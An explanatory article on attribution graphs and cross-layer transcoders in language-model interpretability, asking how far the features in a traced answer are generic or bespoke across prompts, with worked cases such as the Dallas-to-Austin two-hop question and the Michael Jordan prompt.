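# Generic and bespoke features in attribution graphs of language models

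## How an attribution graph is made and read

An attribution graph is a partial diagram of how a language model produced one answer to one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning a person can name. Its edges show how strongly each node raised or lowered another's value. Some of these features are also active when the model answers quite different prompts, while others are active only in a narrow set of cases. When researchers trace an answer this way, how much of the graph consists of each kind?

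Whether features are generic or bespoke affects how much work it takes to understand a model. Researchers can study a generic feature once and then recognise it wherever it recurs, but they have to work out bespoke features, which serve only one kind of question, separately for each behaviour. If bespoke features make up most of every graph, a catalogue of a model's mechanisms might have to grow about as fast as the list of things the model can do. A single graph cannot settle whether features are generic or bespoke. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues liken attribution graphs to "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

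The method in its present form dates from 27 March 2025, when Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technique and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. The core of the graph-building procedure comes from an earlier paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda.

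### From neurons to features

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and output new tokens one at a time. At each token position, the model carries a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token, called its embedding. In each layer, attention blocks and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks read the residual stream and add their outputs back into it. Attention blocks move information between positions. An attention pattern sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, and a separate linear map sets what information it receives. MLP blocks work within one position and pass its vector through a large bank of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

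Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a diagram of this process. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers look for better units with sparse coding. They train a second, much wider network to reproduce the model's internal activity with only a few of its own units active at a time. The second network's units are called features, and the full set from one training run is called a dictionary.

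Anthropic's dictionaries are of a type called the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A feature in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP block there. The feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are then

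$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a function that passes a value through if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Each feature thus has one encoder vector, which fixes what it responds to, and a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, which fixes what it adds there. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the sum of two losses:

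$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The left term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the features approximate the MLP blocks well. The right term is the sparsity penalty. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and keeping that count low.

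Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%, so even with 30 million features it misses a good deal of what Haiku's MLP blocks do.

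The per-layer transcoder is a simpler design whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer. It takes less compute to train but gives longer graphs, since a model often maintains information by amplifying it at one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph in which every node was a Copenhagen feature. The CLT collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it also gives the CLT a different causal structure from the model it imitates. The choice of dictionary also affects any count of reusable parts, since the same concept can occupy one node or seven.

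### From replacement model to graph

The replacement model uses the dictionary's features in place of the original model's MLP blocks and leaves the attention blocks unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on half the prompts is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer, and its errors compound from layer to layer.

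Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, valid for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the clearest account of the steps. Researchers replace each MLP block with its transcoder and add an error term equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a block, at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The resulting model matches the original's activations and output exactly, but it does so by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models respond alike when perturbed. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

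The attribution graph is a map of this local model. It has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have only outgoing edges. They represent activity that the dictionary failed to capture, and nobody can interpret them. A feature has the same encoder and decoder vectors on every prompt, so a researcher can look for it in other graphs and count how often it recurs. These counts exclude error nodes because each one is specific to a single prompt.

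The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and the target, and the matrix $J_{\ell}$ collects every linear route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the place where the target reads, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads with their patterns frozen. The virtual weight is the amount by which the target's input rises through these routes when the source's activation rises by one unit. The part of this weight that runs directly along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, while the part that runs through attention varies with the attention pattern.

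The input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The reason is that nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next. A target's input, or pre-activation $h_t$, is the product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is itself a sum of embeddings, decoder vectors scaled by their features' activations, error terms, and copies of these that attention has carried over from earlier positions. With the patterns and the denominators frozen, each item passes through unaffected by the others, so the product splits into one term per source:

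$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If a dictionary's encoder or decoder has a bias term, the sum also includes a constant. As an invented example, a source with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. If an error node adds 1 and another feature subtracts 0.5, the target's input is 2.5, and the target is active if 2.5 exceeds its threshold. The split holds for the target's input but not for its activation after the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the technique to diffusion models, presents this as an advantage because the sum stays exact and informative even for a feature that ended up inactive.

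One backward pass through the frozen model from a target node gives all the edges into that node. Hanna and Ameisen repeat this for up to 7,500 feature nodes per graph, which takes seconds on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two on a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Reading a graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so analysts keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can still remain. A person then labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes.

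Ameisen and colleagues work through the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for this prompt because only the word's first letter is relevant. All three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merge them into a supernode, a group of features treated as one because they play the same role on the prompt. Using supernodes reduces the graph to three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Each path leads from the word to features that promote its initial in the right place, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

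Researchers do this grouping by hand, and it depends partly on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In the simplified diagrams, the researchers also deliberately omit features they regard as necessary but boring, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. These features may well be reused across prompts, so a published diagram probably makes a computation look more case-specific than the full graph would.

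Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with an intervention, in which they run the original model on the prompt, change the activations of chosen features, and see whether other features and the output shift as the graph predicts. They can suppress features by setting them to zero or to a negative multiple of their usual value, or inject features that were inactive on the prompt. In the acronym case, flipping the sign of the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as the graph implied.

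The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" gives a cleaner example. The 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence, and its graph has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that promote the names of sports in general, including football. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and leads to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group, as expected of parallel paths. The sport path, unlike the Jordan path, looks as if it could serve a question about any athlete, but one graph is not enough to confirm this difference.

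With attention frozen, an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the experiment both depend on the same fixed weights. It is more informative to test whether suppressing A, which weakens B, also weakens C and the final token. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they chose the strength of their interventions somewhat ad hoc, and that they often had to push features well below zero before the output changed. A more systematic check on 20 prompts found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. This is good evidence for the broad outline of a graph, but weaker evidence for any single edge.

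Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. Judging from those cases alone how generic or specific a model's mechanisms are would carry over the same bias.

### The open tools

Outside researchers could not repeat this work on Claude because its weights are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free library for making the graphs and a browser interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, and it was first used on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (August 2025) reported that Neuronpedia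 also made graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and let users test their supernodes by intervention in the browser.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes the library in full. The library came with per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and with both kinds of dictionary for the small Gemma and Llama models. One demonstration repeats an experiment from Anthropic's work on Haiku. Gemma-2-2b normally continues the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the features they labelled as Spanish, it continued in English, still about basketball. At least on this prompt, the model evidently represents language and subject matter with features that researchers can switch separately.

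Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has since provided transcoders of both kinds for the Gemma 3 family, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. Training a CLT now takes less computing power. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with about a million features in total, in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

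Making one graph is now routine, and users had generated more than 7,000 on Neuronpedia by August 2025. Comparing graphs is harder, and Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one coherent account of how a model performs a task. They suggest that people may first need a way to label features and build supernodes at scale, since both are still largely manual.

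## What makes a feature generic or bespoke

Measuring what share of a graph is generic requires a rule for sorting its features. Roughly, a feature is generic if it plays the same role across many prompts in a stated reference set, and bespoke if it plays that role in only a few of them. The reference set, or prompt family, might be fifty questions about US state capitals, every two-digit addition, or a random sample of web pages. There are at least four ways to check whether a feature plays the same role across many prompts, and one feature can pass some of these checks and fail others.

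### Four tests

The cheapest test looks only at activity. For a family $F$ of $N$ prompts, the breadth of a feature $f$ is the fraction of prompts on which it is active at all:

$$b(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in F} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ is active on } p]$$

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, however. A stricter test counts the prompts whose pruned attribution graph $G_p$ contains the feature:

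$$r(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in F} \mathbf{1}[f \in G_p]$$

Only active features can enter a graph, so $r(f)$ never exceeds $b(f)$, and it can be much lower. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So about three quarters of these features are generic for this small family when measured by $b(f)$, but just over a third are when measured by $r(f)$. Some of the difference may come from pruning, since a feature just below the cut-off on one prompt counts as absent there.

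For tasks that can be laid out as a table of inputs and outputs, such as addition, researchers can also count how many cells of the table the feature helps compute. A feature that helps with only a few cells can still be active in many kinds of text, because the same sum can appear in a school exercise, an invoice or a timetable.

The remaining test is removal. Researchers disable a set of parts and see which tasks suffer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, put this into a formula for circuits, meaning the small sets of model parts that drive a task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, and let $T$ be the set of tasks. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

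$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose that removing addition's own circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, while removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is only 5 points, so addition's circuit is hardly specific to addition. The same formula works for a group of features. Removal gives more direct evidence of a causal role than counting does, but it is less precise, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore also remove random sets of the same size and make-up for comparison.

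### Hard cases

The Dallas graph for Haiku contains features that promote the names of capitals in general. Such a feature would probably matter on nearly every prompt in a family of questions about state capitals, on a few in a family of mixed factual questions, and on almost none in a sample of ordinary web text. Whether the feature is generic therefore depends on the family of prompts.

Even rewording a single task can change which circuit is found. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different variants of the same task. It measures overlap as the number of top-ranked edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one variant scored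 39% for faithfulness on a second variant, compared with 93% for the circuit found on that second variant. Testing the first circuit only on its own variant would have made it seem more general than it was.

The prompt family also helps to establish what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give an example from Gemma-2-2b. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is weakly active, at 3.6, on the final word "is", and looks like a detector for that word. On five related prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and its highest value, about 63, comes on a "the" just before "capital city". They conclude that the feature promotes the word "capital". That label may be too narrow, since the next word is "Austin" on the Dallas prompt and one of the others, but the Dallas prompt alone would have given quite the wrong idea.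 Birardi and Paulo argue that a feature can have a clear enough meaning within a prompt family even if it has several unrelated meanings across text as a whole.

The digit-pair feature in Haiku raises a different problem. It is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which covers only 200 (2%) of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Yet it is also active in astronomical tables and journal citations, wherever the model has to add numbers with these final digits to get one ending in 5. The feature is therefore bespoke in the share of sums it covers but generic in the range of texts it is used in, and averaging the two ratings would hide this difference.

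This feature also shows how labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, based on the text that followed it. Such a feature would apply to 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, five times as many as this one does. They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to few inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were so common in their sample texts.

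A feature can keep the same meaning across prompts but do a different job in each. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call features like this multifaceted, because they represent a specific conjunction of ideas of which only one part may matter on a given prompt. The Dallas question needs the Texas part, and the law part is more or less irrelevant. On a prompt about a Texan court, the law part might matter a great deal. A researcher who only counts recurrences would find the feature in both graphs and record it as reused, although its contribution could be quite different in each. The researcher could check this by testing whether the feature promotes the same later features on both prompts.

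Some features combine unrelated ideas. For the basketball prompt, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". If that feature also appeared in the graph for a prompt about corporate mergers, we would learn nothing from it about how the model recalls athletes.

### Abstract, memorised and boring features

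Generic features are often abstract, but some are concrete, and some abstract features are bespoke. In Haiku, the features that are active across several languages are mostly in the middle layers, where the more abstract features also tend to be. Lindsey and colleagues found that concrete features for the "=" sign in the first layer can directly promote simple numbers as answers to arithmetic problems, and any sum written with that sign could use them. In the graph for a journal citation, they found features for journals founded around 1960. The citation does not mention the founding year, so this is a fairly abstract property, and few other prompts would call for it.

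The distinction between generic and bespoke features is also different from the distinction between computation and memorisation. The digit-pair feature is generic because it is useful in many kinds of text, even though it amounts to one entry in a memorised addition table. Haiku computes the answer to the Dallas question in two steps, but it does so partly with bespoke features for Dallas and Texas, which are irrelevant to most questions.

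The distinction between generic and bespoke features is closer to the one between the "boring" parts of a graph, which published diagrams omit, and the interesting parts. Lindsey and colleagues observe that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt do something basic and obvious. On addition prompts, these include features that mark the text as being about numbers and many that make the model more likely to output a number, none of which explains why it answers 95 rather than 94.

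Ameisen and colleagues suggest making this less subjective by taking a family of prompts and leaving out the features present on all of them. This treats any feature generic to the family as boring. For additions, it would remove the number markers, as intended. For questions about capitals, it would probably also remove the features that promote capitals in general, although the model stops naming a capital when researchers suppress them. Whether those features are boring depends on what a researcher wants to explain, because they help explain why the model names a capital at all but not why it chooses Austin over Sacramento.

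A feature can also be boring and bespoke. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph respond only to that word, and their role on that prompt is obvious. So a researcher who ignores the boring parts of a graph will miss both generic and bespoke features, though probably more generic ones.

### Features, edges, paths and supernodes

So far the labels have applied to single features, but a mechanism also depends on how its features connect. Two graphs could contain the same four features but connect them differently. Suppose A and B are active on earlier words of the prompt, and C and D are active at the last position. On one prompt, A promotes C and B promotes D. On the other, A promotes D and B promotes C. This can happen because attention patterns can differ between prompts. All four features are generic for this pair of prompts, but each pattern of connections occurs on only one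 of them.

Comparisons of real circuits support the same conclusion, though the parts they compare are larger than features. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared the circuits for a range of tasks in the small model GPT-2, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, again measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. Edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

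Edges are also harder to compare across prompts than features are. The fixed weight of a direct connection along the residual stream might seem to make it generic by definition. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that with millions of features reading from and writing to the same stream, large weights can exist between features that are never active together. They checked a sample of connections in the 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens of text, and a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that never coincided. Their remedy is to scale each fixed weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by how strongly the source is active when the target is:

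$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the two features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a body of text. The result is zero if the two features are never active together. It is a usable measure of how much an edge matters in general, but it too depends on the text used for the average. It works poorly for inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. It also leaves out connections that run through attention.

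A path can recur only where all of its nodes and edges do, so it can't be more common than its rarest node or edge. Longer paths will therefore tend to look more bespoke, whatever the model is doing. Supernodes have the opposite bias if researchers count one as present whenever any of its members is, because it then recurs at least as often as its most common member. A claim that "most of the graph is generic" might therefore be true of supernodes, partly true of features and false of paths. Features are the natural unit to start with because counting them requires no judgement about grouping, but a count of shared features doesn't show whether they are connected in the same way.

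### From a shared feature to a shared mechanism

Reuse matters mostly because of what people infer from it. An early example is Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In GPT-2 Medium they studied one task in which the model works out who receives something in a sentence with two names, and another in which it names the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both tasks. The authors took this as support for general-purpose reuse, and they had interventions as well as the overlap to go on. Applied to features and with its steps written out, the inference runs like this:

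1. The same feature is active on both prompts.
2. It contributes to the answer on both.
3. It does the same job on both.
4. The features before and after it connect in the same way on both.
5. It is not simply something that every prompt needs.
6. Therefore the model reuses the same mechanism.

A count of active features supports only premise 1. Premise 2 can still be false. For the antonym prompts, 10 of the 20 features active in all three languages were missing from at least one of the pruned graphs.

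The Texas law feature is a problem for premise 3 because a different facet of it may matter on each prompt, and the "synergy" feature is a more serious problem. Even a feature with a single clear meaning can have more than one effect. When Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely output, as they would for the sum alone, but they also contribute to the later steps that lead to 27.

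Both the capital and digit-pair features cast doubt on premise 4. A question that names Texas and one that names only Dallas could end with the same capital-promoting feature, although only the second requires the model to find the state first. Likewise, a plain sum and a journal citation can share the step that adds 6 and 9 to get a final digit of 5, even though the model arrives at those digits in different ways. In such cases it is safer to say that the model reuses a step than that it reuses a mechanism. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar problem about its own comparison of symbolic and natural-language versions of a task. Both versions end in a yes or no, so the model may handle the answer the same way in both without weighing the evidence the same way.

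Premise 5 applies to features that merely mark a prompt as mathematical. They recur on every addition prompt, and would still do so if the model solved each sum by a different method. Li and Subramani similarly object that earlier studies of shared circuits did not separate parts that two tasks share because they use the same algorithm from parts that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the parts common to all six of their tasks is an attention head that mostly attends to the start-of-text marker. This head is about as generic as a part can be, and its presence does not show how the model does any one of the tasks.

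In the GPT-2 comparison by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, node overlap was on the whole a good guide to whether one task's circuit would work on another, with a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common don't transfer and near-identical ones do. In the middle range, overlap was an unreliable guide. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching a capital to its country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it transferred better. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found something similar for simple string operations. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most, yet they did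 worse than other circuits on tasks that were not their own.

The conclusion also assumes that each task has one mechanism that a model could reuse. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each solved the two-names task perfectly with all other connections switched off. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Two researchers could therefore each find a valid circuit for the same task and wrongly conclude that they were looking at different mechanisms. The search penalised overlap, so the result doesn't show that the intact model alternates between two separate circuits.

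An absence of shared features is weak evidence too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. The model might still produce the word in much the same way each time, using narrow features with equivalent roles. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation visible in their graphs as a lower bound. Counting recurring features can overestimate generalisation, by including features whose role changes between prompts, or underestimate it, by missing roles that different features fill on different prompts.

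## Multi-hop recall: capital features and state features

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" mentions neither Texas nor Austin. A model can answer it by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, the unstated link, the bridge entity. If Dallas and Austin often appear together in the training text, a model might instead have learned a direct association between them and skip Texas. A model can reuse the step from Texas to Austin for questions about Houston or El Paso, but the direct association helps only with questions about Dallas.

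Early work on such questions compared a model's answer to the combined question with its answers to the separate facts. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, Press and colleagues (2023) described a "compositionality gap", in which models know both facts but still fail the combined question. Studies of models' internals, including one by Biran and colleagues (2024), then found that a model may retrieve the bridge entity correctly but often not use it in its higher layers. Finding a trace of Texas inside the model is therefore not enough to show that the answer depended on it. An attribution graph also shows the connections that lead from Texas to the answer.

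### The Dallas graph

Haiku completes the prompt with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features in its graph into supernodes. Features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general as outputs. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote a "say Austin" group, and each also promotes the output "Austin" directly. Another group represents the word "state".

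The model needs both the Texas group and the "say a capital" group of features, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose "say a capital" adds 4 to the score of every capital, and Texas adds 3 to the scores of "Austin", "Houston" and the word "Texas". "Austin" then scores 7, "Sacramento" 4 and "Houston" 3. Without the Texas group, all the capitals tie at 4 and the model might name any of them. Without the "say a capital" group, "Austin" ties with "Houston" and "Texas" at 3.

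The graph also contains the shortcut, with positive edges running directly from Dallas features to "Austin" features alongside the path through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues liken this to the coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biology in which a source affects a target in the same way both directly and through an intermediate. They also found a late-layer feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers its probability. They suspect, but aren't sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence.

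We can sort the groups into generic and bespoke by using fifty questions of this form as the prompt family, with one city for each state. The labels suggest the following classification.

| Supernode | Questions it should help with, out of 50 | Where else it should be useful |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 50 | Other text about capitals |
| state | 50 | Other text about states |
| say a capital | 50 | Other questions with a capital as the answer |
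| Dallas | 1 | Other text about Dallas |
| Texas | 1 | Anything about Texas, including its law and government |
| say Austin | 1 | Other prompts that lead to "Austin" |

The Dallas and Texas feature groups look equally bespoke here only because the family has one city per state. If it had five cities per state, there would be 250 questions. The Texas group would still help with 2% of them, but the Dallas group would help with only 0.4%. Like the digit-pair feature in addition, the Texas features cover a small part of the task but a wide range of texts.

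### Suppressing one group at a time

The removal test can check some of these predictions, which are based on labels. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

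The loss of "Austin" would be weak evidence by itself. In experiments on Gemma-2-2b, Birardi and Paulo found that interventions on randomly chosen features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject. The replacement answer is stronger evidence because it fits one half of the question but not the other. Lin reported the same pattern in Gemma. With the "capital" group suppressed, the model answered "Texas", and with the Texas group suppressed, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York.

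Researchers found a similar result in a third model without using a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using its own MLP neurons as nodes. Their graph for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The "state" neurons thus recur across the family as their label suggests, but the removal test found no evidence that this answer depends on them.

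To test the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues wrote fifty questions about state capitals and varied the activity of the neuron in that group with the most influence on the Dallas question. In a majority of the fifty, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is about the most direct evidence of a generic part in these studies, although all fifty questions had the same form. The neuron's automatic description specifically mentions state capitals, so it may have less effect on a question about France.

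A label taken from one prompt can make a component seem more bespoke than it is. The two Llama neurons in the "Dallas" group, for example, are less specific than the group's name suggests. According to their descriptions, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later automated the grouping. Its method compares neurons by which input words drive them and which outputs they raise or lower. It sorted the neurons from all fifty questions into 64 clusters. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a joint Dallas and Texas cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other clusters one at a time had little effect on the top answers.

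### Swapping in another place

If Texas is an intermediate step, then putting another state in its place should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The graph had the same layout, with features for Oakland, California and "say Sacramento". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Lin got the same answer from Gemma by adding a California feature that was not in the Dallas graph.

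This worked without the researchers changing the "capital" or "say a capital" features. That is better evidence of reuse than finding those features active on both prompts, because here they help produce a different correct answer. But it does not show that the model has one general rule for getting from a state to its capital. The link from California to Sacramento may be a separate fact that comes with the California features. The model would then use the same "capital" and "say a capital" features for any state, but have a separate link from each state to its capital.

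Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for places that are not US states. This could still change the answer, but in some cases the injection had to be stronger. They suggest that such features "fit" less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. If so, the slot for a state can take other places but works best for states. One possible reason is that the "say a capital" features active on this prompt favour the capitals of US states, as the description of the Llama neuron suggests. Another is that features taken from a different kind of prompt need a different strength to have the same effect. Checking whether the same "say a capital" features contribute to questions about countries would help to separate these explanations.

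Such swaps can work only if the model represents different states in a compatible way. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) shows how this can fail. In its synthetic setting, a model can learn the two kinds of single-hop fact with features that have nothing in common, and it then cannot combine them. It is as if the model used one representation of Texas when recalling the state from Dallas, but needed a different one to recall Austin. Adding a very simple zero-hop task to the training data reliably let the models combine facts in new pairings.

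Larger models may learn a common format for their representations in ordinary training. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies vectors that, on average across a thousand prompts, make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later. These vectors connect with more of the model's weights, both before and after them, than its other representations do. Suppressing them left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning. If Haiku holds Texas in a format like this, the parts that look up a capital could read it in the same way as the parts that look up a governor, so the format would be generic even though the content is specific to Texas. The paper supports this reading only indirectly, because its method differs from attribution graphs.

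### The Michael Jordan graph

The graph for a one-hop question has a similar split between generic and specific paths. In the Michael Jordan graph that Ameisen and colleagues traced, the path from the word "sport" promotes sports in general, as the "say a capital" features promote capitals. The path from Jordan's name promotes basketball in particular, as the Texas features promote Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Haiku.

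Even the Jordan side is only partly bespoke. Its supernode includes a feature that responds to the two tokens as one name as early as layer 1, but also features for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities. Some of these might well be active on a question about another famous athlete. The basketball features further along the path could also be used in questions about other players. Suppressing them had a large effect on the answer, so they are more than a by-product of recognising Jordan. Swapping in a footballer, as was done with California, would test how much of this path depends on the person and how much on the sport.

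### Sorting features with probe prompts

Sorting hundreds of features by hand for each new question would take too long and risks the kind of mislabelling seen with the "Dallas" neurons. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting sorts them by fixed rules instead. It starts from an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2b, made with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features. A separate language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five related prompts (probes) about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo then measure how active each feature in the graph is on every word of the probes.

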